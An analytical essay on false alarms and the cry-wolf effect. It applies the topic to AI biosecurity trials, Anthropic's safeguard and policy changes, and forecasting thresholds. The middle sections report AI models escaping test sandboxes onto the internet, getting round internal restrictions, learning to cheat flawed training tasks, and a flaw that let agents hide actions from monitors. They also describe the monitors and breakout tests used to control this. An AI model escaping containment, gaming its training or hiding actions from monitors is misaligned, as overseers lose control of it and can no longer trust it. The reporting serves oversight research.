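*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous kinds of laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they were trying to build isn't known to cause disease. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They received no instructions and had to work out which materials they needed.

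The core task was to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of the 76 (6.6%) without. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted 27% and 12%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Fears that a mid-2025 chatbot would give ordinary people a virologist's skills over a summer were wrong.

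But the result is far from proof that the models gave no help. With so few successes in either group, the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds of success almost two times in three. The 95% confidence interval for the chance of success with AI runs from about a quarter of the chance without it to 2.6 times that chance. Most of the other results favoured AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that just missed statistical significance, and people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, but they devised that analysis after seeing the main results.

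The participants were also beginners, who struggle to notice when an AI model is wrong. The models often gave them incorrect DNA sequences, which someone with some training might have caught. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because newer models make fewer of these errors.

The prevention paradox doesn't apply to this trial, because the models had their safety classifiers switched off and so the safeguards can't explain the low success rate. Participants could use several models, including Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-3 as a precaution. The trial therefore came close to directly testing whether the original alarm was justified. It found that the models probably don't have a big effect on beginners, but this result is uncertain.

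Anthropic (2026) drew a similar conclusion six days after the paper's date. It said it had supported a long laboratory trial, probably this one, and that the results were ambiguous. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. It also complained that more powerful models are released before such long studies finish.

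That complaint is fair, because a reassuring result about Opus 4 is weak evidence about a model two generations later and can't justify removing the newer model's safeguards. But if every reassuring result arrives too late to count, no evidence could ever justify removing them, and the precaution becomes permanent by default. The solution is probably a quick test that reliably predicts what people can do in a laboratory. Until someone finds one, a company that keeps its biology safeguards is being cautious under real uncertainty, and this trial isn't enough reason to drop them.

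### What happened to the biology filters

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards. In the same February post, it said it had been working to improve them since activating them.

Anthropic did loosen some biology filters in August 2026, on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. When the filter flags a biology question, the system passes it to another model, Opus 5. The original filter was very broad, and Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that many researchers had found the model would not answer harmless questions. The company spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, the new version cut these hand-overs by about 85% in tests.

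Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, notes that questions about virology and toxicology stayed blocked. Anthropic attributed the loosening to false positives, not to an absence of attacks, and still said that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to someone with bad intentions. A company that had become complacent about biological weapons would be unlikely to keep the strictest limits on the subjects closest to them.

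The change could still have made the model less safe. An 85% fall in blocked questions doesn't measure how many dangerous ones now get through, and a filter tuned to stop fewer harmless actions can miss more harmful ones, as happened with Claude Code's action checker. Anthropic said it had checked that the new filter still caught harmful content. A month later, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Whatever the scientists intended, the company was evidently still looking for misuse.

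A second episode from the same month is more worrying. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own Risk Report disclosed an 11-month gap in which the bioweapon filters did not cover exchanges with contractors. The gap could have come from complacency, if somebody decided that the filters were not worth the trouble. It could also have been a mistake in setting up a system, unrelated to the lack of any biological attack. The length of the gap suggests that nobody was checking very hard, but it doesn't show that anyone had checked more carefully before, as a cry-wolf effect would require.

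### The pledge to pause

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes safety goals that it calls nonbinding, and promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months.

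Anthropic gave three reasons. First, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the thresholds had not led governments or other companies to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company alone might be unable to provide the protections needed at the higher levels. For example, a RAND report on protecting models from theft found that stopping the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by the news site Firstpost, the company was blunter, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

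Critics mostly agreed that Anthropic faced competitive pressure, but disagreed about whether this was an excuse for relaxing its commitments. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by AI companies as worthless. The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had relaxed its commitments under competitive pressure, an account he thinks was oversimplified but not wrong.

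Complacency and competition would lead a company to cut different protections. A complacent company thinks the danger has shrunk, so it would likely cut whatever protects against that danger, including protections that take little money or effort, whether or not its rivals do the same. A company under competitive pressure would likely keep those easy protections, drop the ones that would put it behind its rivals, and make its promises depend on what those rivals do.

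Anthropic's decisions look much more like a response to competition. It kept the ASL-3 protections, which it said it had managed at reasonable cost, and dropped the pause, which could have lost it its market position. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, on the website Mentat, the policy's reasoning is that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on. Anthropic had also become more concerned about biological danger and no longer felt able to argue that the risk was low.

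This evidence isn't conclusive, because most of it comes from the company itself, and a company that had become complacent would be unlikely to say so. The two explanations can also work together, since a promise to pause is easier to give up when nothing terrible has happened in the two and a half years since it was made. Still, a company that believed the danger had shrunk would be unlikely to publish longer and more frequent reports about it.

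*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made a similar accusation, that the company had changed a commitment around the release of Opus 4. If it did, the change came before the biology trial had produced any results, so reassuring results can't have caused it.

The case that false alarms caused complacency is stronger outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain evidence of danger persuaded almost nobody. This resembles how the public reacts to repeated warnings when no disaster follows. But governments may have ignored the warnings because they cared more about economic growth, as Anthropic thinks, which would explain their inaction without an earlier false alarm.

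### The pauses of summer 2026

By July the alarms were about things models had already done. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI investigated and confirmed this in August, so this was not a false alarm, whether or not earlier warnings about AI models escaping control were justified.

Both companies stopped some of their work that summer, and OpenAI did so more than once. In the table, "reinforcement learning" means training a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

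| Company and trigger | What stopped | What resumed, and on what conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before 20 July: a long-running model got round its restrictions during internal use | Internal use of the model | Limited use, with a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them |
| OpenAI, July and August: the Hugging Face intrusion, and signs that the Astra model might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity | Research work that ran code or could reach the internet; reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | Work that met new isolation and monitoring rules; much Astra work and the largest planned training run were still on hold on 18 August |
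| Anthropic, July and August: Claude models got into real computer systems during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Tests, with new rules for outside testers; most training, with a classifier for escape attempts; some environments were still paused on 31 August |
| OpenAI, 20 September: a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | Training of its most capable models | Training from 1 October, without internet access and after repairs |

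Most of these details come from the companies' own accounts, in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In each case the company resumed after adding protections, not merely because weeks had passed without incident. Some of the protections use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much as the work it monitored. OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff should stop the work if the monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is almost the opposite of alarm fatigue, in which people begin to ignore alerts after too many false ones.

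But the companies wrote the conditions for resuming and decided themselves when they had met them, even though a company losing money on idle computers will want to restart. Inertia kept many hospitals from resuming a postponed vaccination in 1999, whereas a company that pauses a training run is under pressure to resume it.

OpenAI's September incident gives some reason to doubt the first set of conditions. A month after the company described its tighter security, another model got onto the internet. The second pause lasted 11 days, according to the company statement in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it restarted.

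Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but in October they said they had not verified the repairs.

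If OpenAI did restart too soon in August, false alarms are a poor explanation, because its most recent alarm had been accurate. Overconfidence in the repairs is a more likely cause.

### Warnings that reviewers dismissed

The closest thing to a cry-wolf effect inside either company appears in Anthropic's account of its training. Models practise on many tasks, and badly designed tasks can teach them to cheat. Anthropic's automated monitors flag suspicious tasks, and people decide whether each flag is right. By spring 2026 the company was producing tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use as cheatable, broken or wrongly set up.

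Anthropic admits that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. It suspects that such flaws contributed to the summer's incidents. If so, dismissing true alarms may have helped cause harm.

This closely resembles the case of the nurses and their bedside monitors, and workload could be the real cause here too. The flags may also have been hard to judge. Anthropic doesn't report how many flags were false or whether reviewers dismissed more of them over time. It responded by making flags harder to dismiss and trying to make the monitors more accurate. More accurate monitors should help if false alarms are the problem, but making flags harder to dismiss should help only if reviewers have enough time to examine them properly.

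The summer also included missed events. Anthropic later reported that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the models showed in these incidents. In the bidding experiment, people became more careful after missed events, and something similar seems to have happened here.

### Since October

Neither company has resumed its earlier pace without further interruptions. On 28 September, OpenAI stopped the planned release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

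On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

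Anthropic chose to slow down for six weeks, nine months after dropping its promise to pause and eleven days after its shares began trading. It still faced strong competition, so competition alone doesn't easily explain the decision. The more natural explanation is that a summer of break-ins made the danger look larger. The delay might also please regulators or the public, and the $81 billion Anthropic raised from new investors makes six weeks easier to afford.

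The delay is also only an announcement so far. Six weeks from 30 November is 11 January 2027, so nobody can yet know whether the company will wait that long or what it will have improved by then. A voluntary delay is also weaker than the old promise, because the company decides each time whether to delay. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. OpenAI similarly said in September that it would slow or stop work that posed an unacceptable risk.

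If visible incidents make companies more careful, a long quiet period could make them less careful. Such a period would be a proper test of complacency, but there hasn't been one yet. The summer's incidents are too recent, and the companies are still adding safeguards.

### A record that could reveal complacency

To recognise complacency, outsiders would need to know three things about every safeguard that a company weakens: what it removed and when, what reason it gave at the time, and what evidence about the danger it had on that date. The date is essential because the same decision can be a gamble before a safety trial and sensible after it. For example, if a company switches off its biology filters in March and a trial in September finds that the model was harmless, the decision turned out well but was still a gamble when the company made it.

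It may be a sign of complacency if a company weakens a safeguard when the evidence of danger has not weakened, and cost, false positives and a rival's behaviour don't explain the change. A stated reason such as "we have seen no misuse" would be an especially strong sign if the safeguard itself could have prevented the misuse.

Part of this record already exists. Anthropic keeps the dated versions of its policy online and published three more between April and May 2026, each with the changes marked. But practice can differ from a written policy, and someone who read every version could still have missed the 133 million exchanges without filters. Companies would also have to record which systems each safeguard actually covered and for how long.

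AI companies should also record how staff respond to the alarms. If reviewers dismiss a growing share of flags after a run of false ones, even though the flags are as accurate as before, that is good evidence of a cry-wolf effect. A company could test this by secretly adding some tasks with known flaws, much as Anthropic showed dangerous commands to testers of its coding assistant. It could randomly vary how many false flags reviewers saw beforehand, then measure the share of planted flaws they caught. This would show whether reviewers had stopped paying attention, before a real flaw got through.

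## When an alarm that will probably prove false is still worth raising

Forecasters who wait until a danger is certain will usually warn too late, but warning earlier means raising many false alarms. The number worth accepting depends partly on what protection costs and how much harm it prevents. It also depends on how many people still respond after the false alarms, so a cry-wolf effect could change the decision about when to warn.

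### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that protection costs *C* and prevents a loss *L*, and that the chance of the harmful event is *p*. People who protect themselves pay *C* whatever happens. People who don't will lose *L* with probability *p*, so their expected loss is *pL*. Protection is worth its cost on average when

*pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*

The 20% threshold in the road-salting experiment came from this rule.

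*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to the fable. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 running to the field, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, then responding costs $60 and could prevent a loss of $600. An honest boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and as many as nine in ten of his warnings could be false.

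People who worry about AI have used the same arithmetic to defend early warnings. If losing the flock is a hundred times as bad as running to the field for nothing, up to ninety-nine false alarms are worth accepting for each real wolf. Ninety-nine is the break-even point because running to the field a hundred times, including once for the real wolf, is as bad as the one loss it prevents.

That limit applies to each kind of warning separately. A forecaster who issues nine false alarms for every correct warning is well within it on average, but some of those warnings may have had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of coming true, which is too low to justify issuing them.

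The rule also assumes that protection works completely and that the forecaster knows the probability. If sheltering prevents only half the loss, the threshold doubles. And the rule compares averages, so a family that would be ruined by losing its flock may sensibly act on a probability below the rule's threshold.

### When the person who warns doesn't pay for the response

A warning may be worth giving for the shepherd but not worth answering for his neighbours. Suppose the shepherd's loss from a wolf attack would be a hundred times the trouble of shouting, while the neighbours, who own only a few of the sheep, would lose ten times the trouble of running to help. He gains by shouting when the chance of a wolf is 2%, but they gain by running only when it is above 10%. If most of his warnings are of the 2% kind, the neighbours do better to stay home, and they may also stay home when he actually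 sees a wolf.

A serious objection to accepting ninety-nine false alarms for the sake of one real one is that the person who raises an alarm may lose little if it proves false, while others lose much more. A mayor who orders an evacuation doesn't lose a week's wages, as the evacuees may. A stranger can send curl's maintainers a false vulnerability report in a minute, and they then spend hours checking it. People who ignore such alarms may be correctly judging how much they would lose by responding.

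The objection is weaker when a response also protects other people. Someone who gets vaccinated may avoid infecting a neighbour, so a ratio based only on the vaccinated person's own interests understates what the vaccination is worth. The lower threshold can then be right for society as a whole, but the people who respond have a good claim to compensation, such as paid leave.

### Two models of lost compliance

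Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate *q*, the share of people who act on a warning. When a forecaster issues a warning, the expected cost becomes

*qC* + (1 − *q*)*pL*

because the people who respond pay *C* and the rest risk *L*. If *q* were fixed, even at a low level, the best threshold would still be *C*/*L*. The threshold should rise only if warning less often makes people more likely to respond.

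Their simplest version assumes that forecasts are reliable, so that events with a stated chance of 30% happen 30% of the time. It also assumes that every probability from 0 to 100% is equally common, and that compliance equals the warning threshold. A forecaster who warns at 40% therefore gets 40% compliance. If protection costs almost nothing, the harm prevented is proportional to

*t*(1 − *t*²)

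where *t* is the threshold. The first factor is the share of people who respond, and the second is the share of events that get a warning. The product is largest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%, although the ordinary cost-loss rule would put the threshold near zero. The UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

The match depends on a compliance curve that is a guess, and probably far too steep. If the forecaster in this model warned every time, half the warnings would be false alarms and nobody would respond. In the bidding experiment, people whose warnings were false more than half the time were still nearly as willing to pay for protection as those with accurate forecasts.

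A milder version sets compliance at *t* to the power of λ, where *t* is the probability at which the forecaster warns and a higher λ means less tolerance of false alarms. With λ at 0.2 and a cost-loss ratio of 1%, warning at 1% gets 40% compliance and warning at 30% gets 79%. The best threshold is then about 30%, which cuts the expected cost by more than half. So even moderate intolerance of false alarms can justify warning much less often.

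Holding back warnings to protect credibility gains very little when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Roulston and Smith put the gain below 5% in that case, because people respond only to near-certain forecasts and the forecaster hardly ever has one. They think extreme weather probably meets these conditions. If pandemics do too, health officials would gain little by withholding warnings.

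Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022) let trust change over time in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*. They simulated 1,000 years of floods in a community whose preparedness depends equally on its memory of past floods and its trust in warnings. Memory jumps after a damaging flood and halves every 25 years. Trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. When a warning comes, a fully prepared community suffers a fifth of the damage an unprepared one would.

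In Sawada and colleagues' model, each false alarm lowers trust by 0.1 and preparedness by 0.05, which raises the damage in the next flood that gets a warning by about 8%. Three in a row raise it by about 27%. They call this an "implicit cost", and it exists even if protection is free. In that case, the best warning threshold in their model is still fairly high, whereas the ordinary rule is to warn at the slightest chance of a flood.

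In their model, trust matters most where levees are high and floods are rare, because memories fade and forecasters get few chances to be right. The same conditions apply to pandemics. If false alarms damage trust much more than missed floods do, the best threshold for issuing a warning rises, especially when forecasts are accurate.

Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that data don't fully support their treatment of trust. It probably makes trust too fragile. Under their assumptions, if three warnings in four were false, every four warnings would lower trust by 0.2, and 20 would take a community from complete trust to none. About three in four American tornado warnings are false, yet most people interviewed after the 17 storms had still responded in some way.

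Sawada and colleagues found that total losses often change very little when the threshold moves slightly from its best value, so forecasters can get it slightly wrong without doing much harm. This result depends less on the exact numbers than some of their others. They suggest it may also explain why surveys disagree about the cry-wolf effect, since places with thresholds close to the best one would show little difference in damage.

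### A worked example

In this invented example, protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100. Over several years, a lenient policy warns of 10 real events and raises 90 false alarms. A strict policy warns of only 7 of those events and raises 7 false alarms.

If everyone responds, the lenient policy prevents losses of 1,000 at a cost of 100, for a net benefit of 900. The strict policy prevents losses of 700 at a cost of 14, for a net benefit of 686. The lenient policy is better even though 90% of its warnings are false.

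Suppose a share *q*₁ of people respond under the lenient policy and a share *q*₂ under the strict one. The net benefits are then 900 × *q*₁ and 686 × *q*₂, so the lenient policy has the larger net benefit if *q*₁ is more than about 76% of *q*₂. In the table, *q*₂ is assumed to be 80%.

| Cry-wolf effect | Respond under the lenient policy | Net benefit, lenient | Net benefit, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
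| None | 80% | 720 | 549 |
| Weak | 70% | 630 | 549 |
| Break-even | 61% | 549 | 549 |
| Strong | 50% | 450 | 549 |

The lenient policy is still better if the cry-wolf effect is weak but worse if it is strong, so the size of the effect matters, not just whether it exists. In the bidding experiment, the group with many false alarms would have bought protection about 92% as often as the group with accurate alarms, well above the break-even point.

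If the estimate from Trainor and colleagues' 17 storms held over the 40-point gap between these two false alarm ratios, the result would be closer. Compliance would fall from 80% under the strict policy to 64% under the lenient one, and the lenient policy would be slightly better. But if only 50% complied under the strict policy, the same estimate would put compliance under the lenient one at 31%, and the strict policy would be better. A cry-wolf effect that cuts the odds of compliance by a given proportion therefore does more damage where compliance is already poor.

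If the cry-wolf effect is strong, the lenient policy does worse than the strict one even when the stakes are higher. Raising the loss from 100 to 10,000 would lower the break-even point only from 76% to 70%, because the strict policy would still catch 7 of the 10 events. People who defend frequent warnings by pointing to an enormous possible loss often miss this. Lower stakes matter more, since with a loss of 20 the strict policy would win by 126 to 100 even with full compliance.

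The example leaves out some effects that would count against each policy. The lenient policy's false alarms about floods might make people ignore the same office's heatwave warnings, and the three events missed under the strict policy might also damage trust.

### Stating the uncertainty

Forecasters can try to protect compliance without warning less. The most thoroughly tested way is to say how uncertain the warning is.

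Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, had students play 100 rounds of a game in which they either paid a fee or risked losing 100 tokens. The fee was 25 tokens for some students and 75 for others. All knew the loss would happen about half the time overall, so without a forecast it made sense to pay the low fee and refuse the high one. Some students also saw the exact chance of a loss in each round, some saw only a recommendation, and some saw both. The table shows how often they took the better action.

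| Fee and better action | Recommendation | Probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, pay (a change from the default) | 62% | 88% | 82% |
| 25, take the risk (a change from the default) | 68% | 94% | 91% |
| 75, take the risk (the default) | 86% | 81% | 83% |
| 25, pay (the default) | 87% | 78% | 83% |

Most alarms ask people to do something they wouldn't otherwise do, as the forecasts did with the students in the first row. Seeing the probability helped those students a great deal. They still followed forecasts less after earlier ones had proved wrong, but this effect was more than 50% larger when they saw only recommendations.

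However, the students in the first row faced at least a 75% chance of loss. The cost-loss rule often justifies warning about events with a 5% chance or less, and stating such a low probability may reassure people too much, as it did in one of LeClerc's road-salting experiments. In the online story *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers hear the probability and still call the boy an alarmist. A forecaster who states a low probability should probably also explain why it is high enough to act on.

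Other experiments tested what happens when an official statement proves wrong. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a government announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine. One group heard that it was 60% effective, and the other that it was 50–70% effective and that the data didn't allow a more precise figure. Both then learned that the true figure was nearer 40%. Trust and willingness to be vaccinated fell about a third of a standard deviation further in the group that had heard the single figure. The groups' final willingness differed less, and that difference could have been due to chance.

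Two larger experiments had similar results. In a study of 2,165 people, Stedtnitz et al. found that giving a range for a vaccine's safety and effectiveness partly protected confidence in it when the results were worse than expected but still within the range. In *When evidence changes*, by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 800 people first read that a new vaccine had no link with heart inflammation. After the evidence changed, people trusted the source more if it had admitted and explained the uncertainty at the start, Dries told the magazine Undark in *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024).

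Admitting uncertainty also seems to do little harm to trust at first. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect. But expressing uncertainty that isn't real can reduce trust. *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans. Those who read a CDC text saying that a link between vaccines and autism couldn't be ruled out were less willing to be vaccinated, and trusted the CDC less, than those who read the earlier text, which said there was no link.

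The vaccine experiments are only indirect evidence about false alarms. Their participants heard news that proved too optimistic, whereas a false alarm is too pessimistic. Learning that a warning was wrong is a relief, so it may damage trust less, in which case stating the uncertainty would prevent less damage. The experiments also measured trust and intentions, not behavior.

### Smaller first steps and conditions for stopping

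Graded measures start with a cheap precaution and add expensive ones only if the danger grows. Suppose a vaccination programme costs 20 and would prevent a loss of 200 in a pandemic. Running it at once is worthwhile only if the chance of a pandemic is above 10%, and the chance is 4%. But officials can make the vaccine for 2 and spend the other 18 only if the disease appears. That plan costs 2.72 on average (2 + 0.04 × 18), compared with an expected loss of 8 if they do nothing. The alarm will probably prove false, but if it does, officials will have spent 2 instead of 20 and nobody will have had an unnecessary injection.

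The plan works only if there is time to act after the disease appears, which was the point in dispute in 1976. In *Reflections*, a chapter of their swine flu report, Neustadt and Fineberg write that leading sceptics in the states claimed they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Six months after President Ford's announcement, with no sign of the disease, sceptical states were still unprepared. A visible danger might have got people vaccinated faster than the early start did.

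Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that officials could have tied mass vaccination to a "trigger everyone could understand", such as a second outbreak of a certain size. They also wanted officials to write down in advance what evidence would make them change course. Ford had publicly mentioned only one condition, that the pandemic might not come, so he had no grounds to reconsider as long as his advisers called it possible. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, similarly recommended fixed points for reviewing such programmes.

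Conditions for ending a measure should also help with compliance, because people may accept a burden more readily if they know what will end it. Ending the measure on those terms also looks more like a plan that worked than an admission of error. These arguments are plausible, but Neustadt and Fineberg were proposing reforms after one failure and didn't test them. Someone also has to carry out the end condition, and in 1999 many hospitals failed to resume vaccinating newborns.

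### Explanations and track records

Officials can explain the reasons for an alarm before or after it proves false. Bolton and Katok tested an advance explanation by telling some students how the game calculated its recommendations. This didn't significantly increase the number who took the better action, although it slightly reduced the cry-wolf effect. LeClerc's explanation of the road-salting advice made no difference.

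An explanation afterwards may work better, because it can address the event people have just lived through. Mackie and Eaves both recommend it, but the tornado and flood studies didn't test it. It also can't help much when there was no good reason for the alarm, as at Carnation.

Bad forecasters can also use the cost-loss rule as an excuse. Someone who warns of dangers with a 1% chance of happening can be wrong ninety-nine times and still claim to have been right. The obvious remedy is to record the probabilities forecasters state and score them against what happens. This would have been impossible in 1976, because senior health officials were proud of refusing to put a number on the chance of a pandemic.

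Scoring forecasts works well for common events but badly for rare ones. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For dangers with a true chance of 1%, an accurate forecaster averages 0.0099 and someone who always says the chance is zero averages 0.0100. Even if the 1% estimate is right, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 warnings of a 1% danger will come true. It takes about 300 warnings without an event before there is good reason to doubt the estimate.

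A tornado office could build a useful track record in a few seasons, but a pandemic forecaster couldn't do so in a lifetime. It would help to score pandemic forecasters on related questions with quicker answers, such as whether an outbreak will reach another country within a month. But someone who is good at those questions may still be bad at judging the chance of a catastrophe.

Publishing the false alarm rate could reduce compliance. People in the tornado surveys thought false alarms were much rarer than they are. If they learned the truth, some might stop taking shelter. An honest weather office should publish the rate anyway and would be wise to explain at the same time why so many false alarms can be worth accepting.
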